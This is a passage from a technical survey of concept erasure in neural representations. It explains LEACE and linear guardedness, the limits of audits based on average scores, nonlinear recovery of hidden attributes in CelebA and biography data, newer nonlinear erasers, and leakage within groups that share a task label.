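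| Cutoff | Women accepted | Men accepted | Difference | Width of the range | Difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −9 and −1 | 90% | 100% | −10 points | 8 | −0.8 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 90% | 10% | +80 points | 2 | +1.6 |
| Between 1 and 9 | 0% | 10% | −10 points | 8 | −0.8 |

The last column adds up to zero. A large difference over a narrow range of cutoffs balances two small differences over wide ranges.

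Han and colleagues proved a related result for probabilities. The difference between two groups' average probabilities is never more than the size of the difference in their rates of positive decisions, averaged evenly over all cutoffs between 0 and 1. If the average probabilities differ, the rates must therefore differ at some cutoff. Even if the averages are equal, the rates can still differ at the cutoff a company uses.

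### Ranking and AUROC

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure that doesn't require choosing a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. The expected AUROC is 0.5 if the score is independent of the group, however common each group is, and the AUROC is 1 if every woman scores higher than every man.

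In the example, a woman outranks a man only if her value is +1 and his is −1, the common values for their groups. This has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and there are no ties, so the AUROC is 0.81.

He and colleagues point out that a linear score can still be informative by this measure when the means are equal. They add that a fitted logistic probe gives everyone the same score, so every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. In the example, X itself has an AUROC of 0.81, so an auditor who reports only the probe's AUROC has confirmed that the means are equal but has learned nothing more about how well X ranks people.

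The figures differ because a ranking depends only on the order of the values, while an average also depends on how large they are. If we move the rare values from −9 and +9 to −2 and +2, everyone keeps the same rank, so the AUROC is still 0.81 and the cutoff at 0 is still 90% accurate. But the means become 0.7 and −0.7, so X is no longer guarded. It was guarded only because a few people's extreme values made the means equal. A later processing step that limits all values to the range from −2 to 2 would have the same effect.

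### An audit rule based on average scores

New York City briefly considered using average scores to test for discrimination. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the rules for these audits. The first draft, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), defined an "impact ratio" for each group. For tools that select candidates, it was the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For tools that score candidates, it was the group's average score divided by the highest group's average. In the draft's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Hispanic women average 47 while white men average 86, an impact ratio of 0.547.

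A tool that computed linear scores from a guarded representation would do perfectly on this test. In the example above, let the score be 50 + 5X, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 100. Then 90% of women score 55 and 10% score 5, while 90% of men score 45 and 10% score 95. Both groups average 50, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But an employer who interviewed everyone scoring above 50 would interview 90% of the women and 10% of the men.

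The final version, DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), replaced the average with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the example, the median is 50, halfway between 45 and 55. The scoring rates are 90% and 10%, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.11, so this version of the audit detects the problem.

The final rule still checks only one cutoff, the median. Filippi and colleagues consider two groups whose scores follow normal distributions with the same mean, 50, but different spreads. Half of each group scores above the median, so both the draft and the final rule give an impact ratio of 1.00. But if the standard deviations are 6 and 14, a cutoff at 60 selects about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second. A cutoff at 40 favors the first group instead, selecting about 95% of it and 76% of the second. *Towards Threshold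 Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) also warns that moving the cutoff can easily destroy parity.

The problem also occurs in real hiring data. Filippi and colleagues obtained the scores that ten models gave to 77,460 candidates of a recruitment company, which used a cutoff of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. They checked each model for gender and for ethnicity, 20 combinations in all, against the four-fifths rule, a US convention that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias. In four combinations, the median and the company's cutoff led to different conclusions. In three of these, the company's cutoff violated the rule but the median did not. Comparing average scores understated the bias in all four.

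The federal government has recently begun to oppose such comparisons. The Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on unequal hiring outcomes are unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

### Guardedness defined by accuracy

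To get a guarantee about decisions, we can define guardedness by accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues did this alongside their definition based on V-information. Let A_V(Z | X) be the highest accuracy that any predictor in the family V can reach with the representation, or the limit it can approach, and let A_V(Z) be the highest accuracy without it. An eraser h ε-guards X in terms of accuracy if

A_V(Z | h(X)) − A_V(Z) < ε.

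They motivate the new definition with a predictor that always gives the correct label a probability slightly above one half. If that probability is 51%, the predictor is always right, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 of a coin flip. This predictor could not be the best log-linear model, because larger weights would make it more confident and push its loss toward zero. The skewed coordinate above is a better illustration for log-linear models. It has exactly zero V-information, but a linear classifier using it has an accuracy 40 points above chance, so it is guarded in terms of accuracy only for ε above 0.4.

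When half the people are women, accuracy-based guardedness limits how much decisions can differ. Take any thresholded classifier, trained for any purpose, and suppose it accepts a share a of the women and a share b of the men, with a at least as large as b. Now use its decisions to guess gender, answering "woman" for everyone it accepts and "man" for everyone else. This guess is right for a share a of the women and a share 1 − b of the men, so its accuracy is

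½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

The best constant guess has an accuracy of ½. If the representation is ε-guarded, the gain of ½(a − b) must be less than ε, so

a − b < 2ε.

If the classifier accepts more men than women, the same argument works after we swap the two answers, again assuming that nobody lies exactly on the boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues state the bound as 4ε because they add the differences for both decisions. Rejection rates differ by as much as acceptance rates, so the sum is 2(a − b), which is less than 4ε.

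With ε = 0.02, for example, acceptance rates differ by less than 4 percentage points. The bound cannot be improved, because on the skewed coordinate the accuracy gain is 0.4 and the acceptance rates differ by twice that, 80 points. The bound holds for any distribution of men and women across occupations, as long as the two groups are equally large overall.

The bound fails when the groups differ in size. In the table of 100 biographies, no classifier beats the 70% accuracy of always answering "man", so the data are guarded in terms of accuracy for every positive ε. But a classifier that accepts everyone with X = 1 accepts 18 of the 30 women (60%) and 22 of the 70 men (31%). An auditor can fix this by averaging the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men, which gives the two groups equal weight. The calculation above then applies whatever the group sizes are.

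Showing that a real representation meets the definition is harder, because the definition concerns the best possible thresholded classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the classifiers in the 2023 BERT experiments with cross-entropy, so their accuracy check gives only a lower limit on what the best classifier could achieve. On the skewed coordinate, a classifier trained this way gains nothing, although a gain of 40 points is possible.

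### Why exact equality means full independence

To close the gap, we could require exactly equal decisions from every thresholded classifier, but this implies full independence, as with the discretized models discussed earlier. The following derivation shows why, using the definition above and Cramér and Wold's 1936 theorem.

Suppose half the people are women and no thresholded classifier is right more than half the time. By the previous argument with ε as small as we like, every such classifier accepts equal shares of women and men. In geometric terms, a thresholded classifier accepts everyone in a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Every half-space therefore contains equal shares of the two groups:

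P(w·X > c | woman) = P(w·X > c | man) for all weights w and all cutoffs c.

For a fixed w, the shares above every cutoff c determine the whole distribution of the score w·X, so this score has the same distribution among women as among men. This holds for every w, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all the scores w·X together determine the distribution of X. X therefore has the same distribution in both groups, which means it is fully independent of gender.

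Conversely, if X has the same distribution in both groups, every rule treats the groups the same on average. Requiring equal decisions from every thresholded linear classifier is therefore as strict as hiding gender from every possible predictor, including neural networks, so the restriction to linear scores no longer makes the problem easier.

The argument depends on exact equality, because every thresholded classifier can make nearly equal decisions for women and men even when a nonlinear predictor can identify gender perfectly. Suppose a representation has 768 coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a person is a woman exactly when the number of −1s is even. The best thresholded classifier is right about 51.4% of the time, so acceptance rates for women and men never differ by more than about 3 points. But the product of the coordinates is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

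### Occupation classifiers after LEACE

Belrose and colleagues tested how erasure affects decisions in practice by using LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for the occupation biographies. They used the same two measures as the 2020 experiments in *Null It Out*. One is the root-mean-square gap between women's and men's *true positive rates*, the shares of people in an occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. The other is the correlation between each occupation's gap and its share of women.

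| | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Correlation with the share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 | 0.867 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 | 0.392 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 | not given |

In the middle row, the gap is less than half its original size and accuracy is two points lower. These results appear to come from a classifier trained on the original vectors and then applied to the erased ones, since refitting is a separate step. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, it regained 0.8 points of accuracy, but about two thirds of the reduction in the gap disappeared. The retrained classifier may have relied more on other features that differ between men and women in the same occupation, but Belrose and colleagues did not test this explanation.

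The refitted classifier matters most in practice because people who receive guarded representations usually train their own classifiers on them. Both classifiers compute linear scores from the same erased vectors, so each has equal average scores across the concept's classes on the data used to fit the eraser, but the gap is almost twice as large for one classifier as for the other.

Score parity cannot settle this gap because it is a condition on all women and all men, while a true positive rate concerns only the people in one occupation. The average "nurse" score among women is a mixture:

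E[score | woman] = P(nurse | woman) × E[score | woman, nurse] + P(other | woman) × E[score | woman, other]

The men's average is a mixture of the same kind. Two mixtures can be equal even if their parts are not. Suppose half the women and half the men are nurses, and the scores are as follows:

| | Nurses | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Men | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The score separates nurses from others in both groups, but less strongly among men, as might happen if most of the nurses in the training data were women. With a cutoff at 1, the classifier identifies every female nurse and no male nurse, although men and women have the same average score overall.

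Even equal average scores for female and male nurses would not guarantee equal true positive rates, because those rates depend on the classifier's decisions rather than on average scores. If the two groups' scores were distributed like the skewed coordinate, their averages would match, but the classifier would correctly classify 90% of the female nurses and only 10% of the male nurses. With 28 occupations, the decision also depends on which score is highest, and taking the highest score revealed gender completely in the four-cluster example. An eraser could instead equalize the means within each occupation, but when gender and occupation are associated, this can conflict with equal means overall.

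## 2023 to 2026: what new data and nonlinear predictors find

When a company removes gender from its representations with LEACE, the guarantee covers only linear predictors on the data it used to fit the eraser. People who receive the erased representations may have new data and may train neural networks. In November 2026, He and colleagues used photographs of faces to measure how much each of these differences matters.

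He and colleagues used CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes such as blond hair, earrings and smiling. Four image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) each turned every photograph into 768 numbers. The researchers chose 85 pairs of attributes. One attribute in each pair was the concept to hide, and the other was a task label, which LEACE does not use.

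They also kept the people separate, so that nobody whose photographs helped to fit the eraser appeared in the training or test data of the attackers (the classifiers that try to recover the concept). From the proportions they give, the eraser had about 93,000 photographs in each round and the attackers about 23,000. After erasure, the classifiers had these AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Classifier | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
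|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | The eraser's fitting data | The same data | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear (logistic regression) | Photographs of other people | Photographs of new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network | Photographs of other people | Photographs of new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The ranges give the lowest and highest of the four encoders' averages over the 85 pairs. The guarantee therefore weakens slightly on new data and fails almost completely against nonlinear predictors.

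### From the fitting sample to new faces

The result in the first row was the same for every pair, round and encoder. This was inevitable, because a logistic probe fitted to data with equal class means gives everyone the same score, however much the photographs reveal about the attribute. A tester who trains a probe on the fitting data and gets 0.5 has confirmed that the software works, but has no evidence about photographs outside that data.

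On new data, the class means differ slightly because the eraser had to estimate them from a sample. He and colleagues give a short argument for the size of the difference. Rescale the representation so that, within each class, every coordinate has a variance of about 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Let δ be the true difference between the two class means, and let δ̂ be the difference in a fitting sample of n inputs, of which a fraction p have the attribute. The error is ξ = δ̂ − δ. One class mean is an average over np inputs and the other over n(1 − p), so the error in each coordinate has variance

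1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(np(1 − p))

LEACE removes the direction of δ̂. If P̂ is the projection onto that direction, then (I − P̂)δ̂ = 0, and the part of the true difference that survives is

(I − P̂)δ = (I − P̂)(δ̂ − ξ) = −(I − P̂)ξ

The survivor consists entirely of sampling error. The eraser has removed the error in one direction out of d and left it in the other d − 1, so the squared length of the remaining difference is approximately

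(d − 1) / (np(1 − p))

This formula does not include the strength of the original signal, provided the signal is large compared with the error. For example, if the true difference in two dimensions is (1, 0) and the sample gives (1, 0.05), removing the estimated direction leaves about (0, −0.05). If the true difference were ten times larger, with an estimate of (10, 0.05), the estimated direction would be more accurate but there would be more signal to remove, so about (0, −0.05) would again remain. With 768 coordinates there are 767 small errors of this kind, and their squares add up.

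For 768 dimensions, the formula gives:

| Size of fitting sample | Share with the attribute | Squared difference left | Difference left, in standard deviations | AUROC along that direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.307 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.852 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.031 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.085 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Ten times as much data makes the squared difference ten times smaller. Rare attributes leave a larger difference because the smaller class has fewer examples. With 10,000 inputs and a rare attribute, "perfect" linear erasure can leave a difference of nearly one standard deviation.

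The last column assumes normally distributed classes and an attacker who knows the exact direction that separates them, so He and colleagues treat it as a rough upper reference. A real attacker has to estimate that direction from their own sample. In CelebA the attackers had about a quarter as many photographs as the eraser, so the squared error in their estimate was about four times the squared difference they were looking for. Including this error gives an AUROC of roughly 0.52 for an attribute that half the photographs show and 0.55 for one that 5% show. The measured values, 0.538 to 0.554, are at the upper end of this range. That is plausible because the formula assumes independent inputs, while CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, and 20 photographs of one face give less information than 20 of different faces. Sampling error alone could therefore explain most or all of the linear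 leak.

Testing a probe on new data is a better check than testing it on the data used to fit it, but the result still measures only what that probe can find. A probe trained on few labeled examples may score 0.51 where one trained on more would score 0.55.

### A different population or a different model

The calculation above also assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the fitting data. If they do not, the class means can differ by any amount, and a larger fitting sample does not help.

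In the previous section's nursing example, female nurses had a score of 2 and other women −2, while male nurses had 0.5 and other men −0.5. Half the women and half the men were nurses, so both averages were zero. If the same eraser and classifier are used in a region where 80% of the women are nurses, the women's average becomes 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, while the men's stays at zero. The representation is no longer guarded, even though only the share of women who are nurses has changed.

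Changing only the class proportions is harmless. If the proportion of women rises from 30% to 60% but women's and men's biographies each look the same as before, the class means stay equal and only the best constant prediction changes. The means can become unequal if the mix of biographies within a class changes.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the model that produces the representation changes. After further training or a switch to a newer encoder, the concept will generally lie along different directions, so the old eraser removes the wrong ones. LEACE must then be refitted on labeled representations from the new model.

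### What equal means leave free

The second jump in the CelebA results, from about 0.55 to about 0.88, arises because LEACE equalizes only the class means, a limit that has no connection to sampling and would remain even with infinite data. The two classes could still differ in their variances, in how their coordinates vary together, and in every finer feature of their distributions.

In the background section's example, squaring the single coordinate x revealed everyone's gender. Neural networks do not usually square their inputs, but the most common nonlinear step in them works just as well. A *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, outputs max(0, x), so it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such units, one applied to x and one to −x, give:

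| | x | max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the women | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the women | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 1 for women and 0 for men, so a cutoff at 0.5 separates them perfectly. A network with a single hidden layer of two units can therefore recover gender from a representation that hides it from every linear predictor.

Equalizing the variances as well may not close this gap. Suppose women are at −1 and +1 as before, while three quarters of the men are at 0, one eighth at −2 and one eighth at +2. Both groups now have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but they still have no value in common, so a slightly larger network can separate them without error. Two distributions can match on any fixed list of averages and still differ in some other way.

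In a representation with hundreds of coordinates, small differences between groups can be enough for a nonlinear predictor to tell them apart. Suppose each coordinate is normally distributed with the same mean for women and men, but its standard deviation is 5% larger for women. Given one woman and one man, guessing from a single coordinate that the person further from the mean is the woman is right only 51.6% of the time. If all 768 coordinates differ in this way and vary independently, ranking people by their total squared distance from the mean gives an AUROC of about 0.91. Coordinates in real representations are correlated, so this is not an estimate for faces.

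He and colleagues attacked the CelebA representations with ordinary networks that had two hidden layers of 256 and 64 ReLU units, and they tuned only when to stop training. An AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903 means that, given one photograph with the hidden attribute and one without it, such a network scores the one with the attribute higher about 86 to 90 percent of the time. Someone with more data or a better network could probably do better. The attributes, such as wearing a necklace, are mostly not private, and He and colleagues use them as stand-ins for sensitive ones.

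### Why guarding one layer does not guard the next

A neural network itself applies nonlinear functions to its representations. In the ReLU example, the two units are the next layer's representation. Women are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a mean of (0.5, 0.5), while men are at (0, 0). The first layer was linearly guarded, but the class means differ in the next layer, so a linear predictor can recover gender there.

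For this reason, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech separately at every layer in their language-model experiments, in a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. The obvious shortcut would be to run the original model once, fit an eraser for each layer and then switch them all on together. They warn that this may fail to erase the concept fully, because each eraser changes the inputs to all later layers. The later erasers would then have been fitted to a distribution that no longer exists. Concept scrubbing goes through the layers in order:

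1. Collect the representations that enter the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply the eraser to those representations.
3. Run the layer on the erased representations to get the inputs to the next layer.
4. Fit a new eraser to these inputs, and continue to the end of the model.

They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens of text. Storing every token's representations between steps took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them from the beginning for each layer would avoid this storage, but the amount of computation would grow with the square of the number of layers. Iterative nullspace projection is unsuitable for this because it removes so many directions that using it at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

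Refitting restores linear guardedness at each layer, but the next layer can still recover the concept. Suppose half the people are women and we apply LEACE to the points above. The women move to (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75), and the men to (0.25, 0.25). Both groups now have mean (0.25, 0.25), as required. But subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives +1 or −1 for women and 0 for men, the same pattern we started with, so another pair of ReLU units would reveal gender again.

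Real models may not do this, because training without an eraser does not reward getting around one. Belrose and colleagues suggest adding concept scrubbing to training, but leave open whether models would then learn to get around it by encoding the concept in a purely nonlinear way.

### Is a linear criterion enough?

Researchers disagree about how much a linear guarantee is worth. *LEACE* defends it first as exact. We can check the guarantee by comparing class means, and the eraser has a formula, so it needs no training run that might stop too early. The method was also about 100 times faster than the 2022 minimax method on the biographies, and it needs only averages and covariances, which a computer can update as data arrive.

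Belrose and colleagues cite research suggesting that neural networks encode many features in linear subspaces, meaning that a feature corresponds to a few directions in the representation. If a network encodes and uses a concept this way, removing those directions removes the information it would have used, and nonlinear methods may be unnecessary.

Akbari and colleagues instead aim to protect against every adversary, which requires the representation to be fully independent of the concept. In their view, a linear eraser leaves the concept in the representation and stops only the weakest attackers from finding it.

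For representations released to others, the CelebA results favor the second view. Recipients aren't limited to logistic regression, and a small neural network undoes most of the protection. Linear guardedness is still a sensible minimum, because without it even a linear classifier can recover information about the concept.

If linear erasure damages a model far more than removing random directions does, as happened with part of speech, this is good evidence that the model was using linearly available information. If erasure makes no difference, the model may still use information about the concept that LEACE left behind. Belrose and colleagues argue that if no predictor in a family can use the concept, the model cannot use it either, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear predictors do not meet this condition for a deep network.

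There is also direct evidence that gender extends beyond a single direction in BERT's representations. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) looked for subspaces in which even a nonlinear classifier could not find gender. LEACE needs to remove only one dimension to defeat linear predictors of a two-valued concept, but they had to remove 618 of the 768 dimensions to bring a neural network's accuracy down to 55.9%. Always guessing the majority gender gives 53.5%. Some of what they removed was probably unrelated to gender, because their search may not have found the best subspace.

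### Matching whole distributions

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim for full independence, so they need a measure of how far the groups' distributions are from being identical. Saillenfest and Lemberger use the *maximum mean discrepancy*. It relies on a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that is 1 when two points coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart, such as exp(−(x − y)²/2). The squared discrepancy is

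average k between two women + average k between two men − 2 × average k between a woman and a man

In the example with women at −1 and +1 and men at 0, two randomly chosen women are equally likely to be at the same point, where k = 1, or at opposite points, where k = 0.135, so k averages 0.568. Two men always have k = 1, and a woman and a man always have k = 0.607. The squared discrepancy is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.355, although both groups have the same mean. With this kind of kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

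LEOPARD searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the discrepancy small. It works better when LEACE is applied first, because training never reduces the discrepancy to exactly zero, and a small remaining value can include a difference in means that a linear predictor can still use. For the same number of dimensions kept, applying LEACE first consistently made gender harder to recover.

Earlier kernel methods mapped the representation into a larger space of nonlinear features and erased the concept linearly there. This protects only against linear predictors in that space, and predictors with a different kernel could still recover the concept. Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, instead trains a neural network to transform the representation and applies the background section's test, which requires that no pair of nonlinear functions have nonzero covariance after the transformation.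 The network is also trained to preserve useful information, and task labels such as occupations can be used to define what counts as useful.

Obliviator estimates its measure of dependence from a sample and minimizes it step by step. This does not guarantee that the measure reaches zero on the whole population, which full independence would require. Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

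### A theorem about an ideal eraser

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, come closer to a guarantee. They train an encoder that turns the representation X into an erased version, and a decoder that tries to rebuild X from the erased version and the concept label Z. The training objective adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for dependence between the erased version and the concept. This is meant to let the encoder drop the concept, which the decoder receives separately, while making it keep everything else.

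They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased version is fully independent of the concept, then no other independent version computed from X retains more information about X. The main step is short. They assume that X determines the concept, so

I(X; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C) = 0 + H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The first term is zero because of independence. H(X | C), the uncertainty about X given the concept, does not depend on the eraser. The eraser therefore retains the most information when the last term is zero, meaning that Z and the concept together determine X exactly.

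In the four-cluster example from the section on classifiers trained on guarded data, women were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The class means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, and a nonlinear predictor can still identify everyone's gender. An ideal encoder would keep only the first coordinate, which is +1 for half of each group and so can't be used to predict gender. Given that coordinate and the person's gender, the decoder can rebuild the second by copying the first for women and reversing its sign for men.

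The theorem assumes independence, so it cannot be used to show that a trained encoder has achieved it, and Simai and colleagues say that training is not guaranteed to do so. The theorem does show that this kind of erasure can remove the concept without losing anything else, but this requires everything else to be independent of the concept to begin with. Biographies do not meet this requirement, because some occupations are much more common among women than among men.

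### What nonlinear guardedness costs

The biographies allow a rough comparison of how much occupation accuracy is lost when gender is hidden. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the first three rows below, and Simai and colleagues measured the last three. They used different test classifiers, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little. Always guessing the most common answer is right 53.5% of the time for gender and 33.5% for occupation.

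| Erasure from BERT's representations | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder of Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

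LEACE lowered the accuracy of a retrained linear occupation classifier by about one point, while full protection against the tested networks lowered occupation accuracy by 6 to 26 points. The newest method lowered it least. The loss also depends on the model that produced the representations. With representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model, Simai and colleagues kept 76% accuracy on occupation when accuracy on gender was about 57%, while Obliviator kept between 50% and 70% on occupation at the same gender accuracy.

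The last few points of gender accuracy also take the longest to remove. Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy on BERT's representations from 99.4% to 70%, and more than five minutes to lower it from 60% to chance.

How closely the concept and the task are associated matters even more. Akbari and colleagues removed race, labeled by dialect, from representations of tweets until attackers were right 55% of the time, and then predicted whether each tweet was happy or sad. They varied how many of the happy tweets were in African-American English, with the opposite share among the sad ones:

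| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Removing race lowered performance by less than one point when race and sentiment were unrelated, and by almost 15 points when the skew was 80%. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the representation are related.

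Some of the loss is unavoidable if the test data have the same skew. In the last row, 80% of the tweets in African-American English are happy, compared with 20% of the other tweets. A classifier whose decisions are independent of race must label the same share of tweets happy in both groups. Whatever that share is, the error rates in the two groups add up to at least 60 percentage points. If the groups are the same size, accuracy is therefore at most 70%, even if the sentiment of every tweet is obvious.

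### How much a failed nonlinear attack proves

All of the gender and race accuracies above come from trained attackers, so a neural network's failure may only mean that its training went badly. The linear criterion avoids this problem because equal class means prove linear guardedness without training any predictor.

When Akbari and colleagues tested a simpler version of their eraser, their neural-network attackers did no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel still recovered gender about 80% of the time. After they compressed the same representation to fewer dimensions and retrained the networks, these did about as well as the support vector machine, so the original networks had missed gender information that was present. They now report the best result from ten attackers (three runs of a neural network and seven versions of the support vector machine).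 This makes them less likely to miss remaining information, but an attacker they didn't try could still recover it.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear adversary without destroying other information is intractable unless we know in detail how the data was generated. They reason that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as finding it, which in the worst case is as hard as breaking a code. Suppose some coordinates of a representation contain a person's gender in encrypted form. To anyone without the key, including the person fitting the eraser, these coordinates look like random noise. Deleting every coordinate that looks like noise might destroy something useful, but leaving the encrypted ones in place would let someone with the key read everyone's gender.

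The methods of 2025 and 2026 do not refute this conjecture, because it concerns all possible adversaries and the methods were tested against only a handful. Ordinary encoders have no obvious reason to encrypt anything, though, so we may learn little about BERT or a face encoder from the worst case. An attacker without the key could also no more find the concept than the eraser could. The danger is a recipient who has more data, computing power or knowledge of the encoder than the person who did the erasing.

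A custodian can't rule out such a recipient by testing. If nonlinear attackers are a concern, He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure or protections outside the representation, such as restricting access and requiring data-use agreements.

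## 2025 to 2026: guarded overall, exposed among inputs with the same task label

Full independence, the goal of the nonlinear erasers, would stop every attacker who sees only the representation, but some attackers have more information. For example, the hospital in the background section wants its X-ray representations to reveal a collapsed lung but not a chest tube. Recipients often also get the diagnoses, because they need them to train their models. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube may still be easy to detect.

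He and colleagues proved that when the diagnosis and the tube are associated, a representation that hides the tube from linear predictors overall but still helps them detect collapsed lungs must reveal something about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

### What the diagnosis gives away by itself

Let W be the task label, here a collapsed lung, and let Z be the concept, here a chest tube. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs with a chest tube, so anyone who knows W can guess Z well without looking at the representation. He and colleagues call this *imputation*. An eraser can't prevent it and can only reduce *conditional leakage*, which is the information about Z that the representation adds for someone who already knows W.

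The association between the two labels, written γ here, is the difference between two shares:

γ = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0)

Suppose a hospital has 100 X-rays. A collapsed lung appears in 40 of the 50 with a tube and in 10 of the 50 without a tube. Then γ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

An attacker who ranks these patients by diagnosis alone places a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Another 32% of pairs share a diagnosis and count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. In general it is ½ + |γ|/2, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling. No attacker can exceed this ceiling if the representation adds no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. An AUROC above it therefore proves conditional leakage, but leakage can still be present when the AUROC is lower.

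*Task-conditional guardedness* rules out conditional leakage to linear predictors by requiring linear guardedness within each group of inputs that share a task label. By the 2023 theorem, this means that among patients with a collapsed lung, the average representation is the same with and without a tube. The same holds among patients without a collapsed lung.

### One hundred X-rays

A representation can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. For example, each of the 100 X-rays could have a representation with two coordinates. The first is +1 for a collapsed lung and −1 otherwise, and the second is +1 for a tube and −1 otherwise.

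| Group | X-rays | Original representation | After LEACE | After task-conditional erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 10 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| No collapse, tube | 10 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |
| No collapse, no tube | 40 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |

LEACE moves every point along the difference between the two class means, which is proportional to (0.6, 1), until the second coordinate is 0. The first coordinate then averages (40 × 0.4 − 10 × 1.6)/50 = 0 for patients with a tube and 0 for the rest, so the X-rays are linearly guarded.

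But among patients with a collapsed lung, the value is now 0.4 for those with a tube and 1.6 for those without. Among the other patients, it is −1.6 with a tube and −0.4 without. Someone who knows the diagnosis can therefore tell who has a tube by using one cutoff within each group.

Within a diagnosis, tube patients always have a lower first coordinate than patients without a tube, but an auditor could easily miss this. A linear probe for the tube does no better than a constant. The first coordinate ranks a tube patient above a patient without a tube in 64% of pairs, well under the imputation ceiling of 80% that the diagnosis alone achieves, which also suggests that nothing has leaked. The overall ranking is misleading because it mostly compares patients with different diagnoses.

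The last column shows the opposite choice. Patients with the same diagnosis have the same representation, so it adds no information beyond W. The first coordinate now averages 0.6 for patients with a tube and −0.6 for those without, because the two groups differ in diagnosis.

### Why both conditions cannot hold

The proof takes a few lines. Let s be a linear score for the task, and suppose that its average depends on the tube only through the diagnosis. It then has some average g₁ among patients with a collapsed lung and g₀ among the others, whether or not they have a tube. The average among patients with Z = z is a mixture of the two:

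E[s | Z = z] = g₀ + P(W = 1 | Z = z) × (g₁ − g₀)

Subtracting the average for Z = 0 from the average for Z = 1 gives

E[s | Z = 1] − E[s | Z = 0] = γ(g₁ − g₀)

Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero, since every linear score must have the same average in both groups. If γ is not zero, g₁ and g₀ must then be equal, so the score no longer separates collapsed lungs from others on average. For any associated pair of labels, a representation can therefore be guarded overall, within each task label, or both, but if it is both, all four groups have the same mean and the linear task signal is gone.

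A covariance identity locates the leak. Let q be the share of inputs with W = 1. For each task label w, let μ_w be the average representation, ρ_w the share of inputs that have the concept, and c_w the covariance of the representation with Z among the inputs with that label. Then

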